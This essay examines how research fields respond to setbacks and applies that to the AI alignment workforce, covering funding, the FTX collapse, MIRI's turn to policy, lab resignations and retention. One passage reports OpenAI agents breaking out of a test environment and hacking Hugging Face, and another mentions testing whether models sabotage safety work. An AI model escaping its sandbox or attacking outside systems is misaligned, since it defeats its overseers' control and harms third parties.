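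Articles related to a retracted paper lost 5 to 10 percent of their citations, and the loss lasted. The penalty was greater when the retracted paper involved fraud or misconduct than when it involved an honest mistake. In an earlier version, Azoulay, Furman and colleagues (2012) also reported that the surrounding field attracted fewer new articles and less funding.

Scientists may have avoided the field because they learned that its foundations were weak, which would be sensible, or because they feared for their own reputations, as Huw Price thinks they did with cold fusion. The economists consider their results consistent with fear for reputation, but they can't rule out the first explanation. The larger penalty for fraud fits both explanations, because being associated with fraud is more embarrassing and fraud also gives people more reason to doubt a group's other results.

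In Science 2.0's *Should scientists handle retractions differently?*, Pierre Azoulay advised journals to explain the reasons for each retraction and help scientists work out what it means for later research. If the stigma is partly a mistake, a clear explanation could protect people whose work didn't depend on the bad result.

Like other studies that count papers, this one can't distinguish people who left research from people who changed topic. One retraction is also a small shock compared with the failure of an entire research programme. The study does suggest that funders and researchers tend to withdraw together, which makes it hard to tell afterwards which gave up first.

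### What it costs to change topic

Hill, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *The pivot penalty in research*, measured how far scientists move from their earlier work and how well the new work does. They compared the journals that a new paper cites with those its author had cited over the previous three years. The score is

pivot = 1 − cosine similarity

Cosine similarity is 1 if the two mixtures of journals have the same proportions and 0 if they share no journals. Suppose a researcher's earlier papers cite journal A 30 times and journal B 40 times, and the new paper cites only A. The similarity is 30 ÷ √(30² + 40²) = 0.6, so the pivot is 1 − 0.6 = 0.4. If the new paper cites only journal C, the pivot is 1.

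Across millions of papers, those closest to their authors' earlier work had a 7.4 percent chance of being among the most cited 5 percent in their field and year, while those furthest from it had a 2.2 percent chance. The gap appeared across fields and at every career stage, and it grew over five decades.

Researchers who are already struggling might be more likely to change topic, which would make pivots look worse than they are. Hill and colleagues therefore also studied researchers pushed to change topic by an outside event, including those who had built on a paper that was later retracted. These researchers moved further from their earlier work than comparable researchers did, and their new papers did worse. Of these results, this is probably the closest to a field losing confidence, because the researchers had a reason to move unrelated to wanting a new subject.

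*Evaluation 1 of "Adaptability and the Pivot Penalty in Science and Technology"* (2025), an outside review of an earlier version, raises three good objections: the benefits of changing topic may take longer to appear, journals' preferences change, and journals are an imperfect way to define fields. The measure is still useful for studying AI winters, because someone who relabelled expert systems as business rules would probably have kept citing much the same journals. A low score could therefore expose relabelling that a keyword search would miss.

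Younger people face the penalty too. *The Costs of Early-career Disciplinary Pivots* (2026) used records of PhD admissions, where applicants have little reputation to lose. Applicants trying to change discipline were less likely to be admitted than those staying in their own. A recommendation from someone who published in the new discipline seemed to remove about three-quarters of the disadvantage, though this result is only suggestive. Those who did change discipline were less likely to finish the degree and no more likely to produce exceptional work. Azoulay, Sadun and Scur describe young scientists as having the most career flexibility, which may be true of moving to a company or another country but seems less true of changing discipline.

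By contrast, *Become a better you* (2021) compared physicists' later papers with their own earlier ones and found that the further they had moved from their earlier topics, the more their citations tended to rise, even after allowing for moves into popular, more highly cited fields. But the comparison includes only physicists who published for long enough to have both early and late papers, so it leaves out those who changed direction, failed and quit. Physicists with disappointing early papers also had more room to improve and more reason to move. Both results could be true if most changes of topic go badly at first and the people who stay in research do well later, though the early results matter more for a postdoc with two years left on a contract.

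Scientists seem to know that changing research topics is hard, and to need much more funding before they do it. The NIH sometimes sets aside money for a particular topic and invites applications. Myers (2020), in *The Elasticity of Science*, used these invitations to estimate how much money it takes to make scientists change direction. He compared how likely they were to apply for topics near to and far from their earlier work, and for larger and smaller sums. Similarity to past work strongly affected whether they applied. The abstract of an earlier version, reprinted in Marginal Revolution's *The elasticity of science* (2018), estimates that moving a scientist by one standard deviation, "a qualitatively small difference", takes four times the funding, or an extra $1 million a year. Those figures imply an increase from about $330,000 a year to $1.3 million.

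Most of these scientists could still apply for money to continue their existing work. A researcher whose topic has lost funding would presumably accept much less to switch, as Charles Rosen's group did when they spent up to two years persuading ARPA to pay for a robot. The estimate is therefore more useful to a funder hoping to attract people into a field than for predicting who will leave one.

American mathematicians changed topic without any such payment. After the Soviet Union collapsed, nearly 10 percent of its mathematicians emigrated, many to the United States, and they were concentrated in subjects where Soviet mathematics had been strong. In *Cognitive Mobility*, Borjas and Doran compared subjects that received many of the newcomers with subjects that received few, and found that Americans moved away from the crowded ones. This is a good natural experiment because the Soviet collapse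 had nothing to do with whether a branch of mathematics was making progress.

This partly conflicts with the idea that it is hard to get researchers to change subjects. The most likely explanation is that staying had become harder too, since more people were competing for the same jobs and the most promising unsolved problems. The Americans could also still use much of their training in their new subjects. But the study is about competition rather than lost confidence, since the subjects they left had gained talented people. It also shows that an influx of new researchers can drive out some existing ones.

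### Who comes in after a leading scientist dies

A field that has lost people can recover only if others join. In *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?*, Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin compared the subfields of 452 eminent life scientists who died prematurely with those of similar scientists who lived. After a death, the scientist's collaborators published much less in the subfield, but people who had never worked with the scientist published 8.6 percent more on average. The additional articles were unusually likely to become highly cited, and their authors were often new to the subfield.

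The newcomers could presumably have come earlier, so something about the leader's presence had discouraged them. The leader need not have obstructed them deliberately, since an outsider may reasonably avoid a subject in which someone else is far ahead. The economists found that outsiders still struggled to enter where the dead scientist's former colleagues controlled funding and publication.

This is some evidence against the view that a stalled field should above all keep its senior people. They can pay students and pass on what earlier attempts learned, which expert-systems companies and machine translation groups failed to do. But they may also keep away people with different ideas. The study doesn't show which effect would be larger in a stalled field, because the subfields it covers were active and could still attract grants. People still believe in those subjects after a senior researcher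 dies, whereas a retraction puts the subject itself in doubt, and the number of new articles falls.

### The same professors and fewer students

Suppose a field has 700 trainees and 300 professors, each dependent on a single grant, and all of them go through a funding gap like those in the NIH study. The field would lose about 43 more trainees than usual and one more professor. Someone looking only at the professors would see almost no change, much as Haigh did when he looked at AI faculty in the 1990s. A few years later, though, fewer people would be ready to fill permanent posts.

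The professors who remained would have good reasons not to change topic, because large pivots tend to turn out badly. Their staying could sustain a worthwhile line of research through a bad period, or it could keep capable people on hopeless research. These studies can't be used to distinguish these outcomes, because they measure citations, grants and jobs, which are all affected by a field's popularity. For example, neural networks would have looked like a poor choice by those measures in 1975.

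The studies disagree most about whether losing junior researchers does lasting harm. If outsiders arrive whenever there is room, as they did after the deaths of leading biologists, new people can replace the trainees who left. But the trainees in the NIH study left for lack of money, and a newcomer would need the same money to take their place. Mulvey reports that American physics departments are already admitting fewer first-year graduate students, both American and foreign. As in the 1970s, the effect on the number of new PhDs will take several years to appear.

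## How have alignment researchers responded to setbacks so far?

Alignment has had several setbacks but no winter. Its workforce and funding grew after a major donor collapsed in 2022 and after OpenAI closed its best-known alignment team in 2024. Most of the prominent researchers who left OpenAI around that time kept working on AI risk elsewhere. The clearest response to doubts about progress came from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), one of the field's oldest organisations, which replaced most of its technical research with policy work and public communication. Nobody seems to have surveyed people who left because they thought alignment was making no progress, so their number is unknown.

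### How many people work on alignment?

Most counts cover AI safety, a wider field that also includes preventing misuse and advising governments. In September 2025 it had the equivalent of about 1,100 full-time workers, of whom roughly 600 did technical research and 500 worked on policy, governance or advocacy. The equivalent figures for 2022 were 300 and 100. The 2025 total is a sum of estimates for 115 organisations, based mainly on their websites. The technical researchers divide roughly like this:

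| Employer | Technical safety staff, 2025 |
|---|---|
| Google DeepMind, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta | 90 |
| Universities | 130 |
| UK AI Security Institute | 50 |
| Non-profits, smaller companies, training programmes and independent researchers | 350 |

These numbers are too low in some places and too high in others. The list counts ten people at the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley, but someone who works there put the number at about 18. It also leaves out many Chinese institutes. But it includes 25 people at a Cambridge centre where perhaps a quarter of the work concerns advanced AI, and it counts the non-profit Apart Research twice.

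The table's figure for the big companies may be too low. In a Bloomberg column, *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, Olson (2026) roughly estimated that AI companies' safety staff might fit on a single transatlantic flight. A large airliner seats about 300 people, so the true number could be three times the table's figure. Either way, safety staff are a small share of the companies' employees, since OpenAI alone had about 4,500 in March 2026, according to Intelligibberish's *Every AI Safety Researcher Could Fit on One Flight* (2026), a post on an unsigned blog.

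Counting by organisation also misses people who work on safety outside safety groups. In one collection of safety papers, a dedicated safety organisation or funder had supported 5 of the 9 papers from 2019 but only 150 of the 954 from 2026, so most of the growth in publications comes from researchers outside the dedicated organisations. If one of these researchers dropped the subject after one paper, no staff list would show it.

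A doubling of the technical workforce in three years works out to about 26 percent growth a year. A curve fitted to the years from 2010 to 2025 gives 21 percent. Both figures are net of departures, so if 10 percent of the workforce left each year, 21 percent growth would require new entrants equal to 31 percent of the workforce.

AI safety has plenty of applicants. Its research fellowships, most of which last a few months, expected to produce 2,000 to 2,500 graduates in 2026, about twice the size of the field's whole workforce counted a year earlier. MATS (2026), one of the best-known programmes, reported about 2,200 applications for roughly 120 places in its summer cohort. But organisations struggle to find experienced researchers to supervise the newcomers. The field could probably replace a junior researcher within weeks, while losing a senior one might also leave several juniors without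 a supervisor.

### Who pays for it?

One donor, Coefficient Giving (called Open Philanthropy until 2025), supplies most of the philanthropic money. The figures below come from the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), which combines public grant records with announcements and guesswork.

| Funder | Given to AI safety in 2025 | Expected in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $400 million | $1 billion |
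| Longview Philanthropy | $60 million | $350 million |
| OpenAI Foundation | 0 | $250 million |
| Macroscopic | $30 million | $100 million |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35 million | $30 million |
| Six smaller funders | About $29 million | At least $50 million |

Coefficient Giving's share was nearly three-quarters in 2025 and is forecast to fall to a little over half in 2026. Some of these sums overlap, because funders also give money to each other. The forecasts are also shaky. Longview's, for example, is double the amount it moved in the first half of the year. The table leaves out what companies and governments spend on their own safety staff, such as researchers at Anthropic or the UK institute, who don't depend on these donors in the same way as researchers at non-profits.

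Coefficient Giving itself relies heavily on one couple, Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna. They have contributed most of the $7 billion it has given to all causes, according to Semafor's *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*. The organisation is trying to rely less on them, and its *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) reports that it more than doubled the money it directed from other donors.

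Much of the new funding will come from AI wealth. One estimate puts the combined philanthropic assets of the OpenAI Foundation and of Anthropic's founders and employees at about $370 billion. The Next Web warns that independent scrutiny of advanced AI is becoming "a derivative of frontier AI valuations". If those valuations fell, non-profits could lose grants just as AI companies were cutting jobs, and researchers who lost a job at either would have trouble finding one at the other.

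### The collapse of FTX in 2022

The field has already lost one large donor suddenly. In February 2022 the cryptocurrency exchange FTX launched a grant-making body, the Future Fund, which planned to spend between $100 million and $1 billion in its first year. Fortune (2022) reported that it had awarded $160 million across all its causes by September. FTX filed for bankruptcy on 11 November. The fund's whole team resigned the same day and warned grantees that the fund would probably be unable to pay what it had promised.

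Alignment's share of the loss was much smaller than the total for AI. *How FTX's Collapse Impacts AI* counts more than $530 million given or promised to over 70 AI-related organisations, but $500 million of that was an investment in Anthropic. The remaining $30 million or so fits a separate estimate that the fund granted $32 million to AI safety between February and August 2022. That was still a large sum for a small field. Open Philanthropy, then the largest donor, gave AI safety about $46 million in all of 2023.

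Researchers who had been promised a grant but not yet paid were in the worst position. *Collapse of FTX deprives academics of grants, stokes fears of forced repayment* (Howcroft, 2023), a Reuters report, describes Korbinian Kettnaker, who had started a PhD at Cambridge that October, relying on a $158,000 grant that had not arrived by November. His college gave him until 31 January to find other funding, and on 1 February he left, after asking the university to hold his place for the rest of the year. He was studying the philosophy of computer science, not alignment, but alignment students with unpaid grants faced the same problem. Researchers who had already received money worried that the bankruptcy court would make them return it.

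Open Philanthropy helped some of these people, though it was also uncertain about its own plans. In *Some comments on recent FTX-related events*, it announced a pause on most new grants for reducing long-term risks, with exceptions for urgent requests, and kept its existing commitments. It then invited applications from stranded grantees, including those working on AI risk, but promised to judge them by its usual standards. It eventually gave $753,162 to help individual grantees with career transitions, which would have supported about 15 people at $50,000 each. This total excludes separate grants to organisations.

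The workforce almost tripled between 2022 and 2025, so the collapse clearly didn't stop people from joining. Nobody seems to have traced the grantees, so we don't know how many people it drove out. They could still be traced, because archived copies survive of the list of 262 grants and investments that the Future Fund had published by June 2022. A study could compare people whose money came through before November with people whose money didn't, much like the study of funding gaps at the US National Institutes of Health, but in a field with far fewer permanent jobs.

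Losing funding has also ended alignment careers in ordinary years. *I'm leaving AI alignment* describes how its writer had nine months of support between January 2019 and January 2020, thanks to the alignment researcher Paul Christiano. Two funds then turned down further applications, and the writer knew of no alignment organisation that would hire someone to work remotely. The budget was $5,000 a month, which also had to cover a freelancer's social insurance. In the subtitle, the writer urges others to stay, which suggests the writer still thought the research was worth doing.

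### MIRI gives up on solving the problem in time

MIRI is the best-documented case of researchers changing course because they doubted that alignment was progressing fast enough. It had already changed direction several times. MIRI's own history describes community-building until about 2012, followed by work on "agent foundations", a mathematical theory of how an ideal reasoner would make decisions. Between 2017 and 2020 it worked mainly on new projects that involved more engineering.

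At the end of 2020, MIRI announced that these projects had made little progress and that its leaders were looking for something more promising. Outsiders could not judge this because MIRI had kept most of the work secret in case it helped people build dangerous AI. MIRI then spent several years on what it calls "reorienting".

In its next strategy update, MIRI (2024) concluded that the whole field was very unlikely to make progress quickly enough to prevent human extinction, and made persuading the public and governments its top priority. MIRI's *April 2024 Newsletter* (2024) gave two reasons for the change: its leaders had grown more pessimistic about solving alignment in time, and somewhat more hopeful that governments could agree to halt the development of the most advanced AI. The release of ChatGPT in late 2022 had made politicians and journalists much more willing to discuss the risk.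 MIRI therefore moved to policy partly because it saw new opportunities there, much as Widrow's group had moved to antennas in the 1960s.

Some technical work continued at first. When Roko (2024) asked a question on an online forum, a MIRI staff member listed a new communications team, a new technical governance team, and some alignment research, "though much less than before". By December, MIRI (2024) was writing that alignment research had gone "far too slowly to prevent disaster".

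In the terms used earlier, the staff who moved to the governance team changed field, while anyone who moved from research to public communication left research. All of them kept the aim that had brought them into alignment, so their moves are hard to see in a headcount. The 2025 count lists MIRI's technical group, of about ten people, as closed and puts MIRI's remaining work under advocacy. Someone who moved from one to the other would not count as a loss in the total of 1,100. The non-technical part of the field grew from about 100 people to 500 in three years, and some of them may be former alignment researchers who lost hope in a technical solution, though nobody seems to have checked.

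MIRI's judgement also differs from the usual idea of a stalled field because it measured alignment research against a deadline set by the progress of AI itself. A field can learn something every year and still be too slow to meet such a deadline. Someone who expects powerful AI to arrive later, or who thinks the problem is easier, could accept MIRI's description of the research so far and reasonably stay. Most of the field did carry on with technical work. Its researchers may have disagreed with MIRI about the deadline, or about whether newer methods that experiment on existing AI models were making progress. Their salaries also depended on the work continuing.

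### OpenAI's Superalignment team

In July 2023 OpenAI created a Superalignment team, led by its chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, and Jan Leike, an alignment researcher. The team's goal was to work out within four years how to control AI systems much more intelligent than people. OpenAI promised the team a fifth of the computing power the company had secured by then. Sutskever and Leike resigned in May 2024. OpenAI then dissolved the team and moved its remaining members into other research groups.

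Leike explained his resignation on X, writing that he had disagreed with OpenAI's leaders about priorities for some time, that his team had struggled to get enough computing power, and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". He had no complaint about the research itself, and later that month he joined Anthropic to lead a team working on the same problem.

Sutskever left on friendlier public terms. In his farewell message, he said he was confident that OpenAI would build safe AI, and in June he co-founded Safe Superintelligence. But six months before resigning, he had voted with other board members to dismiss OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, so he may not have given his full reasons for leaving in the message.

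Other OpenAI staff had reason to keep quiet. Until May 2024, people leaving the company risked losing shares they had already earned if they refused to sign an agreement not to criticise it. Daniel Kokotajlo, who worked on governance, refused to sign. He said he had lost confidence that OpenAI would behave responsibly as its systems became more capable, and he later founded a group that forecasts AI development. Someone who needed the money might have signed and given colleagues a neutral reason for leaving, so public statements from this period probably understate distrust of the company.

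Two more researchers moved quickly between organisations. John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder who took over its alignment work after Leike left, went to Anthropic in August 2024. He wanted to concentrate on alignment, and he denied that OpenAI had failed to support it. Six months later he left Anthropic for a new AI company, Thinking Machines Lab. Leopold Aschenbrenner resigned with the rest of the Future Fund team in November 2022 and then joined OpenAI's Superalignment team. OpenAI dismissed him in April 2024 over an alleged leak, and he now runs an investment firm.

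### The resignations of early 2026

The next cluster of departures attracted more attention than its size justified. Intelligibberish's *The People Paid to Keep AI Safe Are Quitting in Droves* (2026) describes a single week in February when people left Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI, but names only two of them.

- Mrinank Sharma led Anthropic's Safeguards Research team and had worked on defences against AI-assisted bioterrorism. He resigned on 9 February with a public letter warning that "the world is in peril" from AI, bioweapons and "a whole series of interconnected crises". The letter was vague about what, if anything, Anthropic had done wrong.
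- Zoë Hitzig had been a researcher at OpenAI for two years. In an essay for the *New York Times*, she objected to its plans for advertising. Intelligibberish's *AI Safety Researchers Are Fleeing the Labs They Built* (2026) reports that she feared ChatGPT could manipulate users, who had told it about such things as their medical fears.

Hitzig distrusted her employer's business decisions. Sharma's reasons are harder to classify. Neither of them seems to have argued that alignment research had stopped working. Two of xAI's co-founders also left within a day of each other, but there is little reason to count them as alignment researchers.

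Two resignations are also fewer than ordinary turnover would produce in a year. If the four largest AI companies employ 90 technical safety researchers and 10 percent leave each year, that is nine departures. Some of them would probably fall in the same month by chance, especially if the companies paid bonuses or released shares on the same dates. More people may have left quietly in February 2026, but the published accounts don't show a mass departure.

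In the same month, OpenAI disbanded its Mission Alignment team, whose job was to keep the company's work in line with its stated aim of benefiting humanity. A company can close a team but keep its members by giving them other work, as OpenAI did with much of the Superalignment team.

### Reasons for leaving

The table sorts these people by what they did and the reason they gave. The last row, a case of exhaustion, comes from *What happens after we bring people into AI safety*, an essay based partly on a summer 2026 residency for people entering the field. One resident had planned to change their whole life to work on AI safety but burned out quickly and returned to a more conventional career. Besides the workload, the resident already found it hard to separate work from private life, and their housemates and friends in the San Francisco Bay Area talked about AI too.

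| Who | What they did | Response | Stated reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kettnaker, 2023 | Suspended a PhD outside alignment | Unclear | Lost funding |
| Writer of *I'm leaving AI alignment* | Stopped alignment research | Left alignment; next job unclear | Lost funding |
| MIRI, 2024 | Moved to policy and communication | Changed field or left research | Doubt about progress |
| Leike, 2024 | Continued at Anthropic | Persisted | Distrust of employer, lack of computing power |
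| Sutskever, 2024 | Founded a company | Persisted | A new project |
| Schulman, 2024 | Continued at Anthropic | Persisted | Wanted to concentrate on alignment |
| Kokotajlo, 2024 | Forecasts AI development | Changed field | Distrust of employer |
| Aschenbrenner, 2024 | Runs an investment firm | Left research | Dismissed |
| Sharma, 2026 | Left Anthropic | Unclear | Unclear |
| Hitzig, 2026 | Left OpenAI | Unclear | Distrust of employer |
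| A resident, 2026 | Returned to a conventional career path | Probably left the field | Exhaustion |

Nobody in the table relabelled their work, as one would expect while the name "AI safety" attracts money. Some researchers may even have adopted the name, so a few of the 954 safety papers from 2026 could be work they would once have called robustness or software testing.

Only MIRI gave doubt about progress as its reason, but this doesn't mean the reason is rare. Reporters write about a resignation when it embarrasses a well-known company. A young researcher who decides their research isn't working and takes an ordinary software job has no complaint against an employer and little reason to publish a letter. People may also give the reason that is easiest to say. It is less painful to write that a grant ran out than to write that they stopped believing in the work, and both can be true if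 they made little effort to get another grant.

These cases show that each kind of departure happens, and that distrust of an employer often leads to another job in the same field. They can't show which reason is most common. It can also be unclear which reason came first, since exhaustion and doubt about the research may each contribute to the other.

### How many people stay?

The available retention figures cover people who went through training programmes. In *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?*, Clay examined 647 LinkedIn profiles from nine fellowships and found that about 80 percent of alumni were still working in AI safety. He calls this a rough indication. He had no formal definition of AI safety work and judged many cases by eye. His sample left out anyone who didn't mention the fellowship on LinkedIn, and people who have left the field are probably less likely to mention it. It also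 included some current fellows, who had not yet had a chance to leave.

If 80 percent of a group remain after t years, and the same share leaves every year, then

annual exit rate = 1 − 0.8^(1/t)

That is 20 percent a year if the average fellow finished one year ago, 11 percent if it was two years and 7 percent if it was three. Clay doesn't give the average. Some of the missing 20 percent may also never have had a job in AI safety, which would make them failed entrants, not leavers. He estimated that about 30 fellows, or 4.5 percent, had taken jobs outside the safety teams at leading AI companies. He has no figures on why anyone left.

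An earlier MATS survey gives a similar total, but some of the work it counts is insecure. Of the alumni who replied, 49 percent were working or interning on alignment or related research, and another 29 percent were doing alignment research independently. Independent researchers usually depend on short grants, so the 78 percent who had "stayed" included many people in much the same position that *I'm leaving AI alignment* describes before the refusals arrived. Clay also found that 11 percent of fellows had gone on to another fellowship, which keeps them in the field without giving them a lasting job.

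In a 2025 MATS survey, at least 83 percent of respondents from every cohort reported belonging to an AI safety organisation, though some cohorts had only four or six respondents. MATS warns that the 123 people who replied were disproportionately engaged and successful, and treats the results as an upper limit on what the programme achieves.

A mental health survey of about 80 people working on AI safety, other large-scale risks, animal welfare and similar causes looks more worrying. Fifty-nine percent reported burnout, and 45 percent had considered cutting back or leaving. Twenty-nine percent reported hopelessness or depression, but there is no way to tell whether the state of alignment research was the cause. The sample was self-selected. The survey also combined cutting back with leaving, so the 45 percent would include people who had only considered working slightly less. After the 2025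 funding cuts, far fewer American scientists left than had said they intended to, and the same is probably true here.

Surveys of current researchers have a different problem, which is that they omit people who have left, however pessimistic the respondents are. AE Studio's *Key takeaways from our EA and alignment research surveys* drew on about 375 alignment researchers and members of the effective altruism movement, which has supplied much of the field's money and many of its recruits. In February 2026, 59 leaders and thinkers in AI safety and related fields gave a median estimate of 25 percent for the chance of human extinction or permanent loss of power before 2100. Many researchers evidently keep working despite expecting a serious risk of failure. Some stay because of that risk, so pessimism about the outcome may be a poor predictor of who will leave.

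## How far does the comparison between past fields and alignment hold?

The comparison holds fairly well for funding, because a few donors support much of alignment research and junior staff would lose their jobs first if a donor withdrew. It is weakest on the job market. Companies were cutting AI staff when expert systems failed, but alignment could stall while AI companies are hiring heavily, so discouraged researchers could move to well-paid work on making AI more capable. The effect of failure also differs, because bad translations gave sponsors less reason to fund machine translation, while AI systems that misbehave give companies and governments more reason to fund alignment.

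| Point | Earlier fields | Alignment |
|---|---|---|
| Number of funders | ARPA dominated American AI funding from the mid-1960s | One donor dominates philanthropy, but companies and governments pay their own staff |
| Outside demand for skills | Strong for Widrow's filters, weak after the expert-systems bust | Very strong |
| Ease of renaming | Easy: "business rules", "computational linguistics" | Easy: "security", "reliability" |
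| Motive for entering | Mostly curiosity or a career | Often fear of a catastrophe, and increasingly a good job |
| Cost of experiments | Low for neural networks in the 1970s, enormous for the Super Collider | Low for theory, up to millions for work on large models |
| How people recognised a stall | A missing training method, or a comparison with human translators | No agreed test |

### Who could afford to carry on?

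Coefficient Giving dominates AI safety philanthropy much as ARPA once dominated American AI funding, but an alignment researcher can apply to more funders than a symbolic AI laboratory could in 1970. The UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development* lists 14 outside backers of the Alignment Project, a £27 million fund that made its first 60 grants in February 2026. One of them is CIFAR, which supported Hinton's group when neural networks were unpopular. Others are OpenAI, Microsoft, Anthropic and Amazon's cloud business, which might all cut their funding at once if the AI boom ended.

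Individuals have fewer options. The *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* describes one fund that gives grants of $5,000 to $200,000 to independent researchers and new projects but is in a "transitional period" and may pay late.

Most neural-network researchers of the 1970s held salaried posts in other subjects and ran cheap experiments. Fewer alignment researchers could do this, because universities employ only about a fifth of AI safety's technical staff. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* describes the work moving to companies and better-resourced non-profits. Computing can also cost more than staff. According to DIGIT, the Alignment Project offered grants of up to £1 million and cloud computing credits of up to £5 million. A tenured professor who lost a sponsor could continue with theory or small models, but would struggle to repeat experiments on the largest models.

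### How would anyone know that alignment had stalled?

In 1962 Rosenblatt could say exactly what neural networks lacked, and ALPAC could compare a computer's translation with a human's. Alignment researchers don't even agree on how hard their problem is. *How Hard a Problem is Alignment?* discusses a diagram by Chris Olah of Anthropic with five levels of difficulty. One is comparable to the Apollo programme, which cost about $200 billion in today's money. Several years without a breakthrough would be a bad sign if alignment is much easier than that, but if it is as hard as Apollo, nobody should expect a few hundred people to have solved it by now.

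Geoffrey Irving, chief scientist of the UK's AI Security Institute, told DIGIT that progress on alignment was "not happening fast enough relative to the rapid pace of AI development". MIRI had used the same standard when it gave up most of its technical research. Irving concluded instead that alignment needed more money, and his institute started a fund. So people can agree that a field is falling behind and still disagree about whether to leave it.

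A public failure may even create work. In July 2026 a group of OpenAI's agents broke out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. OpenAI called in two non-profits, Redwood Research and METR. The Next Web's *The nonprofit that investigated OpenAI’s rogue agents runs on a $36m grant* reports that three of their researchers spent six days on OpenAI's premises. Government agencies, companies and religious groups have also sought help from METR, which tests what AI models can do, according to 金融界's *年薪50万美元都招不到人，AI安全行业陷入人才短缺困境* (2026), a Chinese summary of a Business Insider report.

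This would protect the field better than it would protect any one approach. A donor who saw an alignment method fail could instead fund a different method, monitoring or policy.

### Could the AI boom draw people away?

The closest parallel to the current job market is the boom of 1984, when Roger Schank complained that companies were luring people out of research. *Why We Opted Not to Work at the AI Labs* (Frazier, 2026) makes a similar complaint about AI companies hiring professors and students away from universities.

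The pay in AI is attractive. LinkedIn reported in August 2026 that a typical American AI vacancy offered about $177,000, against $80,000 for other jobs, and that AI vacancies had roughly doubled since 2023. But that gap exaggerates the temptation for many alignment researchers, who already have AI jobs. METR advertises salaries of up to $503,000, and InternetUA's *Компанії різко нарощують найм фахівців із безпеки ШІ* (2026) gives a maximum of $325,000 for a data scientist on OpenAI's safety team. These maximums are for particular posts, and shares in a company about to go public could be worth far more than the salary.

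The temptation is greater for people on small grants. *I'm leaving AI alignment* gives a budget of $60,000 a year, about a third of the typical AI salary now. Reports in 2025 put Meta's signing bonuses for top researchers at up to $100 million, but very few alignment researchers would get such an offer, and a Meta spokesman denied that anyone had received that much as a bonus.

AI researchers also change jobs often. Huxiu's *AI 人才的天价年薪，定价权握在买方账本手里* (2026), an article on a Chinese business site, reports that Meta hired 778 research scientists in a year and lost 785. It also reports that Anthropic's researchers had a median of 0.8 years' service, which mostly reflects growth. Anthropic's research staff grew by about 150 percent. If that growth took a year, at least 150 of every 250 researchers had joined during that year, so the median would be under a year even if nobody had left.

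An alignment researcher may be able to move into capabilities work without changing employer. *What just happened?* argues that alignment researchers helped the leading companies advance AI, and that the distinction between alignment and capabilities research has lost most of its meaning. Someone who trains a model to follow instructions safely could gradually turn to making it follow instructions better, perhaps without noticing the change. But the distinction still holds for some work. A company has little commercial reason to test whether its model would sabotage a safety project, so a researcher who stopped running such tests would clearly have changed direction.

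A stall in alignment research during an AI boom would therefore be more like Widrow's choice between a stuck problem and a thriving application than like the job losses of 1990. Researchers could leave by choice, and the most employable might leave first.

### What would hold people in?

Many people work on alignment because they think the stakes are enormous, and that belief can outweigh a better offer or distrust of an employer. In *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, Benton (2026) explains a move to METR by arguing that AI agents smarter than any human could exist within a couple of years and that "humanity may not survive this transition." Benton published it early because another Anthropic researcher, Jacob Coxon, had resigned that week. Coxon's resignation drew wide attention to the risks (Perrigo, 2026, *The AI Tipping Point*).

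Fear of a catastrophe keeps people committed to preventing it, but not necessarily through research, which is why MIRI's staff moved into policy. Someone who joined the field because they expected dangerous AI by 2028 might also lose confidence if it hadn't arrived by 2032, whereas Rosenblatt's curiosity about the brain didn't depend on a prediction.

Newer recruits may have more ordinary motives, such as salary, and people who join for the salary are more likely to leave for a better-paid job. InternetUA reports LinkedIn figures showing that AI safety vacancies rose 91 percent in a year. But the category is broad enough to include child-protection policy, and the figures don't show how many vacancies were filled.

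In December 2026 six companies promised to create more safety jobs. SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed with the White House to form internal teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the month, according to a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. They also agreed to announce a process for monitoring "the alignment of models around critical areas". The pledges are voluntary, and the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work, as Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*.

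If each company added ten people and each auditor assigned another ten, that would make 120 jobs, a fifth of the technical safety workforce. The real number could be much smaller, because companies might rename an existing safety team instead of hiring.

Auditing organisations may struggle to fill these posts. Irwin (2026), in *Independent AI auditors have a recruitment problem*, found that too few people have the skills the strictest proposals require. Illinois passed an auditing law in July, and a Massachusetts bill would require yearly audits plus an independent assessment of catastrophic risks about every four months. Beth Barnes, who founded METR, says it could raise enough money to grow to many times its present 35 staff but can't find the people. In 1990, by contrast, expert-systems specialists had too few jobs to go to.

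An alignment researcher who became an auditor would be changing fields, though, because auditors check whether a company's precautions work, while alignment researchers try to invent better ones. If auditing paid well and alignment research seemed stuck, the AI safety workforce could keep growing even as alignment research shrank.

### Did the UK institute change its work along with its name?

Britain set up its AI Safety Institute in November 2023. The government's announcement, *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute*, described a wide remit, from bias and misinformation to humans losing control of AI. In February 2025 Peter Kyle, the technology secretary, renamed it the AI Security Institute.

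In the UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, Kyle promised that the renamed AI Security Institute's work "won't change". But the same announcement added a team on criminal misuse and said the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. Ten days later, in UK Parliament's *AI Security Institute* (2025), Kyle wrote that the new name better reflected priorities the staff had always had. That statement still included risks "from the models themselves", the part closest to alignment.

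Critics disagreed about how much the name mattered. The AI Now Institute's *AI Now statement on the UK AI Safety Institute transition* described the change as a turn towards defence and national security. The Center for AI Policy's *AI Safety Is Becoming AI Security* called arguing over names a waste of time, as long as such institutes studied technical failures as well as misuse. It compared studying only misuse to worrying about an aeroplane's pilot and ignoring the aeroplane.

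The institute's later work suggests that this was mostly relabelling. It launched the Alignment Project within months. Its *Our priority research areas* describes the alignment problem in terms of security, covering how to stop AI systems taking actions that "pose risks to our collective security" and how to design systems that would not attempt them. In April 2026 the institute also published research on sycophancy, the tendency of AI models to tell users what they want to hear, which has little obvious connection with national security.

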